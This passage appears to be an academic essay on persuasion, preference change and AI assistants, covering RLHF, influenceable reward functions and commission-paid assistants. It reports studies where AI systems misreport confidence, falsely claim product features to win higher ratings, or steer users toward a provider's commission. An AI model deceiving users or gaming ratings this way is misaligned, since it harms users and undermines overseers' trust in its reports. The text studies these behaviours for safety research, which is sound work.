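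Rational listeners should also consider who is speaking. Chiang and Knight found that newspaper endorsements of political candidates had large effects on voting intentions only when a paper endorsed a party it usually opposed. But people don't always discount biased advice enough. In a laboratory experiment, participants earned money for accurately estimating the number of coins in a jar. They saw the jar only from a distance and relied on advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for higher estimates, participants guessed 28% higher, even though they knew how the advisers were paid. The error was in the participants' beliefs, because they wanted only to be accurate.

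If messages can change behaviour without changing beliefs, then uninformative content should sometimes work. Bertrand and colleagues tested this with a South African lender that posted loan offers to about 53,000 former clients. They randomly varied the interest rate and the design of the letter. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand by about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points.

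If this view is right, people should also go out of their way to avoid some messages. Information can't leave a rational listener worse off on average, but a message that works through emotion or social pressure can. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier hung notices on doors in the Chicago suburbs a day before charity collectors visited. The notices reduced the share of households at home by 10% to 25%, and when they included a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 30%.

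The photograph and the door notices are good evidence that persuasion doesn't work only through information, but weaker evidence that it changes what people want, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow's preference-based class includes models with fixed tastes. For example, someone who hates refusing a collector at the door may have hated it for years. The photograph might also have worked by getting information to clients, if it led them to read an offer they would otherwise have thrown away.

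The yoghurt study doesn't rule out a change in tastes either. People who have eaten a yoghurt know more about it, but their tastes may also be harder to change. An advertisement that works only on people who haven't tried the yoghurt could be informing them or shaping tastes they are still forming.

### Signals that change attitudes to risk

A person's willingness to take risks is also a preference, and it may be easier to influence than a taste for music or yoghurt. Liu's *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) adapts Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of the prosecutor and the judge so that the listener's attitude to risk can change. The speaker controls only the rule that sets how likely each signal is in each possible state of the world. The listener knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly after the signal, and later learns the true state.

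The listener first judges a risk by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%, a measure financial economists call average value-at-risk. After learning the true state, the listener judges the outcomes that are still possible. Liu requires these later judgments to be consistent with the original one, a condition called time consistency. As a result, the listener's later attitude to risk depends on what they believed before they learned the state.

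Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, 50 of them in a bad state, and every outcome in the bad state is worse than every outcome in the good state. The worst 20 outcomes are then all in the bad state, so if that state occurs, the listener judges it by the average of the worst 40% of its outcomes (20 of 50). Now suppose a reassuring signal had first lowered the listener's estimate of the chance of the bad state from 50% to 25%. The worst 20 outcomes would then come from a group of only 25, so the listener would judge the bad state by the average of the worst 80% of its outcomes. That average includes many milder outcomes, so the listener would be less cautious.

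Liu writes the worst share a listener starts with as 1 − *α*. In a given state, the listener uses the share (1 − *α*)*Z*, where *Z* is the weight the listener gives that state. Here 1 − *α* is 0.2, and the signal raises *Z* for the bad state from 2 to 4.

Liu asks when a speaker who wants the listener to see less risk can gain by sending signals. Signals can help only if there is some belief that would change the listener's attitude in a way that reduces the risk they perceive on average. Even then, the speaker may not gain, because a signal that reassures the listener in some cases has to be balanced by one that alarms them in others. Liu derives conditions under which the benefit of the reassuring signal outweighs the harm from the alarming one. Liu also applies the analysis to reinsurance, where one insurer takes on some of another's risk, and finds that the reinsurer gains from designing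 the signals in some settings but not in others.

Someone who believes in fixed tastes could accept this model, since the listener's starting attitude and the rule for revising it never change. The speaker also influences the listener only through beliefs, so the model does not describe Ben, whose beliefs stayed the same. But the effect can outlast the belief that caused it. Two listeners may both know that the bad state has occurred and still judge it differently, one by the worst 40% of outcomes and the other by the worst 80%, because they received different signals earlier.

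### Evidence that choices leave out

The main difficulty for the view that persuasion changes wants is that choices alone rarely reveal such a change, as Ana's and Ben's identical purchases showed. Data on whole industries have a similar problem. Comanor and Wilson studied 41 consumer-goods industries and found higher profits in those that spent more on advertising relative to sales. This is what we would expect if advertising made customers loyal and less sensitive to price. But Dorfman and Steiner had shown that a monopolist maximizes profit by spending a share of revenue on advertising equal to the sensitivity of demand to advertising divided by the sensitivity of demand to price. So if customers don't care much about price for some other reason, a company will both charge high prices and advertise heavily, even if its advertising changes nobody's tastes. Bagwell concludes from research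 on particular industries that no single view of advertising is right in all settings.

A better test would offer users a choice that doesn't depend on how likely they think the premium features are to be useful. Suppose the seller promises a full refund if the features prove useless. A user then pays only if they prove useful, and should accept any price below the weight they put on them. Ana would pay up to 20 and Ben up to 30. The earlier user who ended up with an estimate of 0.5 and a weight of 24 would pay up to 24. This would show the change in preference, which wasn't visible when that user cancelled after hearing the true chance.

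The refund removes only one belief, however. Ben might pay 30 because he now expects the features to save him more time. Researchers would also need to ask users what they expect the features to do, both before and after the conversation, and to include a comparison group that didn't have the conversation, because wants can change without persuasion. It would also help to give users the same facts, add an emotional appeal for some of them chosen at random, and repeat the refund offer some weeks later. If the appeal raised the price users would accept, their expectations stayed the same and the difference lasted, it would be hard to explain the result without a change in what they wanted.

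## The view that there are no fixed preferences to distort

To say that the assistant raised the weight Ben puts on the premium features from 20 to 30 is to assume that he had a weight of 20 before he asked. He may never have thought about it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often work out what they prefer only when they are asked, and that the question affects what they come up with. In that case, 20 is what Ben would have said in one conversation and 30 is what he said in another. Neither is an original preference that we could compare with the other, so we would have to judge the assistant by how it influenced him.

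### A preference that depends on the question

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They showed 173 students pairs of bets that paid almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (an average payoff of $3.95), and the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (an average of $3.94). The students first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

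No single ranking fits both answers. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather have the safe bet. If the student traded on those answers, a dealer could sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for $4, leaving the student with no bet and $2 less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the two tasks made people start from different features of the bets. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the $16 they could win and don't adjust it down enough. When they choose between the bets, the near-certainty of winning matters more. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away in experiments with real money, but it persisted.

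Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this and similar research that measuring a preference helps to create it. They also mention an experiment in which people liked a treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same.

The students' answers don't show which method was more accurate, so it is hard to argue that they had a true ranking and one method measured it badly. A better defense of fixed preferences is that the bets were worth almost the same, so the students had little reason to prefer either. Someone who has been a vegetarian for twenty years probably won't change their mind about meat because a researcher asks for a price instead of a choice. Kanwal and Tran themselves cite research showing that choosing something changes how much people value it mainly when their preferences were already weak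 or uncertain. The view that there are no fixed preferences is therefore most plausible for things people rarely think about, probably including the extra features of an online service.

This matters for the test that promises users a refund if the features prove useless, because the test relies on users' prices, and those may favour large possible gains. With a comparison group, the test would still show whether the conversation changed users' prices, but it would not show that either group's price was the true one.

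### Changing answers on purpose

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers collect large numbers of preferences by asking people to compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and they use the answers to train the system. The training has to assume some rule by which people make these comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make people's answers fit the rule.

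Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a marker, including how many points each object and type of ground was worth. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person can compare two routes by adding up the points each one earned, or by judging how far each one fell short of the best possible driving. These methods can favor different routes, since one route may pick up a few coins and end far from the marker while another heads straight for it but hasn't arrived yet.

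The researchers compared people exposed to some kind of influence with people exposed to none. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the influence had no effect.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did answers move towards total points? | Did answers move towards quality of driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
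| Trained people to work out the figure | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly (*p* < 0.05) | No significant change |

In the rewording experiment, the comparison group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers also tried two new wordings in a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. With ten people per group, neither significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted answers towards a rule the researchers weren't aiming for.

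Training people to judge routes by the quality of the driving didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired them out. They reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to add up points. In addition, untrained people already tended to judge routes this way, which left less room for a shift.

The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as independent, although answers from the same person probably resemble each other, so the *p*-values may make the results look more certain than they are. Giving different answers about outcomes and about decisions also isn't inconsistent, because those are different questions. The experiment that displayed extra figures is more convincing because every group answered the same question and nobody told them to use the figures.

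Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without trying to change the underlying values. Everyone had learned the same points, so there was a fixed standard behind the answers. The experiments therefore show that answers can change while values stay the same, which is a weaker claim than that people have no settled values. Still, software that learned from the answers usually found almost perfect routes more often when the researchers had steered people towards the rule it assumed, even when they had changed only the wording.

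### The order of an assistant's questions

Assistants also ask questions. Someone who wants a restaurant may first have to say whether they prefer meat or fish. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models a user who doesn't yet know how much they value each option. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user can sense only the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. This repeats until one option is left.

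Suppose a user would value an evening at a trattoria at 8, a steakhouse at 5 and a sushi bar at 0, and the steakhouse pays the assistant's provider a commission. If the assistant first asks "The steakhouse, or something else?", the user compares 5 with an average of 4 for the other two and picks the steakhouse. If it first asks "The sushi bar, or something else?", the user compares 0 with an average of 6.5 and picks "something else", then chooses the trattoria over the steakhouse. Asking about the steakhouse first leaves the user with an evening worth 3 less, although every question was reasonable and the user chose freely each time.

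This power has limits. Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead the user to an option worth less than the average of all the options. Here the average is about 4.3, so the assistant can never sell the sushi bar. The assistant also doesn't know the user's values in advance, so with a fixed order of questions it may earn only a tiny fraction of what it could earn if it knew them. If it picks its recommendations at random, with suitable probabilities, it can guarantee itself an average of at least 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount, where *n* is the number of options, which is half for three restaurants.

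In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant that asks questions in a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers accept, and the others choose for themselves. Banchio concludes that rules about what assistants say are not enough, and that we should also ask who designs the order of their questions and for what purpose.

This is a mathematical model, not an experiment, and real people don't sense exact averages. The model also gives the user fixed values that the user hasn't discovered, so we can say that choosing the steakhouse left the user 3 worse off. If the user would only have come to like the trattoria during a conversation about it, there would be no 8 to compare with the steakhouse's 5. The two situations may feel the same to the user, because a user who went to the steakhouse never finds out what the trattoria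 would have been worth.

### Preferences that an AI system can alter

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task by specifying the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, and how those actions change the state. A reward function, which normally stays fixed, scores each step, and the system learns to earn the highest total. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function depend on a person's state of mind, *θ* (theta), which the system's actions can change. The score for a step is *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the old state of the world, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the new state. The same person can therefore score the same step differently at different times.

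In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a believer, and he goes back to normal if the system then does nothing. The original Bob scores each day the system does nothing at 10 and each day it shows him conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob scores a day of nothing at −100 and a day of conspiracy theories at 100. The table adds up the scores for three days, starting with the original Bob.

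| Whose scores count | Do nothing for three days | Show conspiracy theories for three days |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. So no way of running the system is best for both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that engineers might give a system in such cases.

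**Real-time reward** scores each day by the preferences Bob has that day. The system shows him the theories because two days at 100 outweigh a loss of 100 on the first day. More generally, changing someone's preferences is the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead, if the change is permanent and the person's average score afterwards would be higher than any they could have had without it.

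Under **myopic reward**, the system considers reward only one day ahead. It compares −100 with 10 and leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a believer, it compares 100 with −100 and keeps him that way. A myopic system will also use clickbait, which gets clicks today but makes people trust its recommendations less tomorrow. It is also less capable because it can't plan.

**Final reward** scores the whole period by the preferences Bob has at the end. People often judge better with hindsight, but here the system determines which preferences Bob looks back with. Conversion is worthwhile even over a single day, because the converted Bob scores that day at 100, while the original Bob scores a day of doing nothing at only 10. Standard RLHF resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

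**Initial reward** uses the preferences Bob has at the start, so the system leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, it keeps him one and converts him again if he stops believing. The objective can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every day −10.

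**Privileged reward** uses whichever preferences the designers think are the right ones, such as those Bob would have if he were calm and well informed. It works if the designers choose well, but the objective includes no method for choosing. It would also push Derek into poetry if they chose his ambition as the standard.

**Natural-shifts reward** uses the preferences the person would have had at each point without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, so it doesn't tie people to their starting preferences in the same way. But it doesn't reward helping someone develop in a way they wouldn't have managed alone. Derek still ends up an unhappy poet, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry without the system.

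**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the system from changing how preferences develop and, within that limit, maximises day-by-day satisfaction. This prevents unwanted influence, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist that worked under such a rule could hardly do its job.

Carroll and colleagues call the last objective **ParetoUD** (UD for "unambiguous desirability"). It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rules out any permitted policy if another scores higher under some of those preferences and the same under the rest. Dixit and Norman similarly test advertising by both old and new tastes. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory.

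Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but the researchers also describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and would want the nudges even on days when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone, but Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

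One could respond that the numbers leave out something important. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the cases. Their *θ* combines beliefs, preferences and emotions. Bob ends up with false beliefs, and Diana may not. Someone who thinks tastes stay fixed could say that we object to Bob's conversion because it misinforms him, as the assistant misinformed Ana. That explains our reaction to Bob well, but it doesn't help with Diana's case if she agrees about all the facts whether she is tired or energetic.

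Four of the objectives also depend on something that may not exist when an assistant asks questions. Initial reward requires preferences that existed before the conversation. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD require knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. But if Ben's preference forms while someone is asking him about it, then even a neutral question influences it, and silence might leave him with no preference at all.

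### Judging how a preference changed

If we can't distinguish Bob from Diana by the numbers, we might be able to by how they changed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system that avoids changing people will also prevent changes they would welcome. They want the system to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. That researcher would welcome a system that made them enjoy mushrooms, but not one that put them off mushrooms for good.

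People also care about what causes their preferences to change. Ben might be happy to value the premium features more after trying them, but not after an assistant has spent ten minutes telling him that his colleagues are getting ahead. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them say which ones it should treat as real.

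*Constructive Alignment* turns the idea into limits on what a system may do. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of who they are to lasting values. They also separate what an AI system does from how it presents options and asks questions, because designers and institutions control the presentation. A system may then try to improve people's lives only within these limits:

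- It must not cause too much conflict between the layers, as when a job taken to support a family leaves no time for the family.
- People should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- Their preferences must not move too far from where a chosen comparison would have taken them.
- Their factual beliefs must not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

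Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences, but they are rules that designers would impose, and a particular user might not share them. Together they can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight objectives can't do. The converted Bob approves when he looks back, so a rule that required only approval in hindsight would let the system convert him, but the rule about factual beliefs forbids it. An honest nudge to exercise doesn't break the rule about factual beliefs, and it might satisfy the others too.

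Whether an assistant exceeds the limit on how far preferences may move depends on what its effect is compared with. Suppose that over three conversations an assistant raises Ben's weight from 20 to 23, then 26, then 30. Compared with a Ben who stays at 20, the gaps are 3, 6 and 10, for a total of 19. If a human salesperson would have raised it to 22, 25 and 28, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. If the designers allow a total of 10, the assistant breaks the limit by the first comparison and keeps it by the second. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for education it might be a human tutor. They leave the comparison and the size of the limits open, so their proposal is a framework for making these choices and can't yet be used to judge whether Ben's assistant did anything wrong.

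Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* offers a more definite comparison for opinions on public policy. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens with different views discuss an issue in a structured way, and researchers measure their views before and after. The paper proposes that an AI system should influence people's views in the way that taking part in such a poll would have. This compares the user with a person who went through a good process, rather than with one whom AI never influenced. The standard is sensible for politics but hard to apply to matters such as software plans, on which few people would hold a deliberative poll. An assistant could also use flattery to produce the same change of opinion that a poll produces through discussion, so matching results don't prove that the process was equally good.

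### Counting past and future selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* starts with decisions a person makes alone. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may prefer a life without children now but expect to value being a parent after becoming one. Pettigrew proposes that people think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. They would then decide using their current beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of how much those selves value each outcome.

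Ben now believes the features have a 0.4 chance of being useful. If his earlier valuation of 20 and his later valuation of 30 count equally, the average is 25, and the features are worth 0.4 × 25 = 10. That equals the price, so either plan is fine. If the earlier valuation counts for more, the features are worth less than the price, and he should stay on the basic plan. This assumes that both valuations are on the same scale, which Dixit and Norman were unwilling to assume about tastes before and after a campaign.

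The method is less attractive when someone else decides which future self will exist. Suppose the assistant had raised Ben's weight to 60 instead of 30. The average would be 40, the features would be worth 16, and buying premium would look clearly right. The more the assistant changed Ben, the better its recommendation would seem. Designers could avoid this by ignoring preferences that an assistant created for its own benefit, but they would need a separate way to identify those preferences.

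In a later paper, Pettigrew takes up this kind of problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Under a common test, a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, since the new values may be the only reason for the approval. Pettigrew looks for a different test based on combining the values of several selves.

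### Whether meta-preferences can change too

If an assistant can change what Ben wants, it may also be able to change what he wants to want. It could first persuade him that ambitious people welcome pressure, and then pressure him with his approval. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could do this. Meta-preferences also seem as likely as other preferences to depend on how the question is worded. Ben might agree to "advice that helps you see what you're missing" and refuse "messages that make you want to spend more", even if both phrases describe the same conversation.

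Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't usually change their wish to be healthy. Something as serious as a chronic illness might change that wish. Their reply is reasonable for a single conversation about a software plan, but less reassuring for an assistant that someone talks to every day for years. Ashton and Franklin also say that nobody knows how easily a system could change people's meta-preferences.

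Another option is to record the user's meta-preferences before the assistant can change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it may hold her to a wish she has outgrown, but if it complies, it may be helping her break a promise to herself.

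Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. When a user disowns a value, the adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, or the user may have changed their mind or be making excuses. Lang suggests that the adviser and the user reason about it together, and that each can ask the other for reasons. A sudden, large change with no obvious cause would need a better explanation than a small one, but the adviser would never have a veto. This makes sense for Alice, who could explain that her doctor has changed her diet. It works less well when the assistant supplied the reasons she now gives.

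Lang also explains why users can't be free to revise everything. Suppose an adviser uses some method to decide which changes of mind to accept, and the user asks it to replace that method. If the adviser uses the old method to approve the new one, it gives up the authority its approval rested on. So some part of the method has to stay fixed, whatever the user comes to want.

Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual beliefs could be one of those fixed parts. It forbids an assistant from making users' beliefs less accurate, even when a user has come to enjoy being misled. The drawback is that the standard no longer comes entirely from the user, so somebody has to defend it on other grounds. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this is manageable, because people already help friends and relatives through changes in what they want, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory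 of which self's preferences should count.

Another advantage of a fixed rule against deception is that we can apply it without knowing what Ben's weight was before he asked. The rule would prohibit the assistant from lying to him about the features, but not from repeatedly reminding him, openly and truthfully, how far ahead his colleagues were. Whether those reminders were acceptable depends on how Ben wants others to persuade him, and a long enough conversation might change that too.

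## A principal-agent model with both channels

When a seller pays an assistant's provider a commission on each sale, the provider has a reason to care what the user does after the conversation. The effect of the commission is easiest to see by starting from a model without it, such as the one in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, by Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins. The commission and the premium-plan numbers are added here for illustration and don't come from any published model, though several published results apply to them.

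### An assistant with no stake in the choice

In Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins's model, a user can exchange messages with an AI consultant before choosing an action. With a single user, the user's payoff is *u*(*a*, *ω*) − *c*(*τ*), where *a* is the action, *ω* (omega) is the true state of the world, *τ* (tau) is the transcript of the conversation and *c* is the conversation's cost to the user. The consultant's payoff, *v*(*τ*, *ω*), doesn't depend on the action, so the consultant has "no temptation to persuade" the user to choose a particular one.

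The model makes this assumption because a deployed assistant usually sees only the conversation. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because success will look good on a résumé, but the AI consultant never finds out how the project went. As safeguards, the user can also decline to ask and has the final say over what to do.

A consultant like this can still give worthless advice without lying. In the paper's example, the user chooses between product A, which is worth 0, and product B, which has two features. Each feature is equally likely to be good or bad. B is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise, or −0.25 on average, so without advice the user picks A. The consultant may report one feature, truthfully, and its designers reward it for how much the report seems to improve the user's prospects. Reporting a good feature scores 0.5, because the other feature is good half the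 time and B is therefore worth 0.5 on average (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1). Reporting a bad feature scores 0.

The consultant therefore reports a good feature whenever there is one, which happens three times in four. A user who understands this learns only that the features aren't both bad. B is then worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, no better than A. If the consultant had picked a feature at random, its advice would have been worth 0.25 on average, and a report on both features would have been worth 0.5. The problem comes from rewarding advice for how helpful it seems at the time. The paper suggests that users could judge it in hindsight instead.

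### Adding a commission

Suppose now that the seller pays the provider 3 if the user upgrades to premium and nothing otherwise. The provider's payoff then depends on the user's action.

Online travel agents are in a similar position, because hotels and airlines pay them different rates of commission. Yao Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, had simulated travellers consider the same trips twice, once with a message from an assistant that knew about the commissions and once with a plain factual message. The assistant's message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs when one language model played the travellers, and 3.5 more when another did. The 143 pairs were borderline cases that a message could easily tip, and the models were small, so these figures don't measure how much real travel sites steer people. Liu also points out that a company can't detect steering by counting bookings, since recommending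 a better trip increases bookings too.

In the first version of the premium-plan model, an answer can change only the user's estimate of *p*, the chance that they will find the features useful. *p* is 0.6 for half the users and 0.2 for the other half. The assistant can tell which group a user is in, but users can't, so they all start with the average, 0.4. At a weight of 20, the features are worth 12 to the first group and 4 to the second, so only the first group should pay 10 for them.

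An honest assistant tells each user the right figure, while one that works for the commission says 0.6 to everyone.

| What the assistant does | What the user does | User's average result | Provider's average commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells each user the right figure | Believes it | +1 | 1.5 |
| Says 0.6 to everyone | Believes it | −2 | 3 |
| Says 0.6 to everyone | Knows this and ignores it | 0 | 0 |

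In the second row, half the users gain 2 and the other half lose 6, so on average they lose 2, as Ana did. This is 3 worse than with an honest assistant. One unit of the difference is destroyed information, which even a wary user can't recover because users can no longer tell from the answer which group they are in. The other two units are exploitation, which a wary user avoids by ignoring the answer.

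This way of dividing the loss comes from *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), which studies an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task. The user can do the task herself or pay the agent a fee that is less than the effort would cost her. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The paper proves that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of its two-round game. If users assumed that every report was honest, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence in a hard task without harming its reputation.

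They then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the agent and gave it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that a trusting user would therefore lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Destroyed information accounted for 71% of the loss and exploitation for the rest. The portion due to destroyed information grew from 59% to 95% as the share of honest agents rose from 10% to 90%.

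By this estimate, teaching users to be wary would recover less than a third of the loss. But the experiment used one model, calculated users' responses instead of observing people, and assumed how the agent would behave in the second round. The split also depends on the stakes. Exploitation is the larger part in the premium example because a wrong purchase loses 6 and a right one gains 2.

A provider that expects wary users would do better to lie less, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If it said 0.6 to everyone in the first group and to just under a third of the second, it would earn almost 2 per user, compared with 1.5 if it were honest.

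### Letting the answer change the weight

In the second version of the model, an answer can also change the user's weight, *w*. If a user starts with *p* = 0.4 and *w* = 20, the provider can now make a sale either by raising *p* above 0.5, as it did with Ana, or by raising *w* above 25, as it did with Ben.

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) presents a model close to this one. Advertising, which may come through a language model, raises what a consumer would pay from *x* to *y*, and larger increases cost the advertiser more. In one extension, the campaign's designer also decides how much consumers learn about how well the product suits them. The best plan for maximising the seller's profit is then "no information and all hype".

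The premium plan shows why a seller might want users to know little. If users don't know which group they are in, the features are worth 8 to all of them, and raising the weight from 20 to just over 25 makes everyone buy. If the assistant tells them first, the features are worth only 4 to the second group, so it would have to raise that group's weight above 50 to make them buy.

Honest information therefore gives users some protection against changes in what they want. An assistant that told the truth but raised everyone's weight to 30 would sell premium only to the first group. The second group would value the features at 0.2 × 30 = 6 and refuse, as they would at a weight of 20.

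Dai and Koh measure a buyer's gain either as *x* minus the price or as *y* minus the price. Ana and Ben both started out willing to pay 8 and ended up willing to pay 12, so each lost 2 by the first measure and gained 2 by the second. The second measure may be right for Ben, but it is wrong for Ana, who was willing to pay 12 only because she believed a false figure. Dai and Koh deliberately leave open how advertising raises what people will pay, which is reasonable for studying prices. But we have to keep *p* and *w* separate to compare Ana's loss with Ben's.

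### What a user gains by knowing about the bias

Information can't leave a rational listener worse off on average. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) extends this classical result to listeners with biased beliefs. Arghal and colleagues prove something similar for their game. A user who knows how dishonest agents report, and has correct beliefs about how many agents are honest and able, never does worse than if she did every task herself. In the premium example, such a user gets 0 rather than −2.

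Ben doesn't have this protection because the assistant makes no claim that he could discount, even if he knows in advance that it will raise his weight to 30. He has the final say over the purchase, but he decides using his new weight. By his old weight, asking leaves him 2 worse off than not asking.

The answer changes if the assistant also tells him something useful. Suppose it truthfully tells him whether his chance is 0.6 or 0.2, but also raises his weight to 30. He then buys only if his chance is 0.6, which gains him 1 on average by his old weight, so he should ask. If the assistant would instead raise his weight above 50, he would buy in either case and lose 2 on average by his old weight, so he should not ask.

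All this assumes that people act on the preferences they have at the time. Ben might notice that he is keener on the features than he was in the morning and decide to act on his earlier preferences. But he can't discount his new weight on the features as inaccurate, as he could a doubtful claim. He would need some other reason to prefer the old weight, and he may not see one now that he cares more about the features. A spending limit that he set before the conversation and couldn't lift during it would protect him even if he no longer wanted it.

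Being wary can also hurt the user. Arghal and colleagues give an example in which a user knows exactly how dishonest agents report but underestimates how many agents are capable. After a failure, she stops using agents that would have served her well and ends up worse off than a user who believed everything. Similarly, a user who wrongly suspects an honest assistant of working for a commission misses out on the average gain of 1.

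### What satisfaction ratings reward

Developers often train assistants on users' ratings, so it matters when users give them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this with chatbots that gave shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but a simulated customer had to ask about them. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings customers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the purchases got worse. By the end of training, the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. One customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely said that two of the products had it.

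The researchers trained another chatbot on ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase. It told the same customer that none of the products had 8K resolution, and its customers' purchases improved during training. In a separate study, human participants also got better results from this kind of chatbot and were more satisfied with it. The models were small, but the experiment supports the suggestion in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that users should judge advice in hindsight.

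The table applies the same idea to the premium plan. It assumes that users rate an answer by how much they think they gained from it, on average.

| User | Rating straight after the answer | Rating after learning the true chance | Result by the old weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| A user who gets an honest 0.4 and stays on basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting until users know the facts corrects Ana's rating but not Ben's. An assistant trained on the later ratings would learn not to make false claims, but it would score higher for raising Ben's weight on the features than for leaving it unchanged, and higher still for raising it further. If Ben came to value the features at 40, he would rate the answer at 0.4 × 40 − 10 = 6. The later ratings resemble the objective that Carroll and colleagues call final reward, which evaluates everything using the preferences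 a person ends up with.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. They treat the customer's preferences as fixed, so their theory covers only the information channel. If a conversation changes those preferences, the customer's opinion of the outcome will depend on the conversation even though the outcome itself doesn't. One solution would be to rate each purchase against requirements the customer wrote down before the conversation, though this amounts to choosing the old preferences as the welfare standard. The researchers' own measure of a good purchase is similar, because the customer's requirements don't change.

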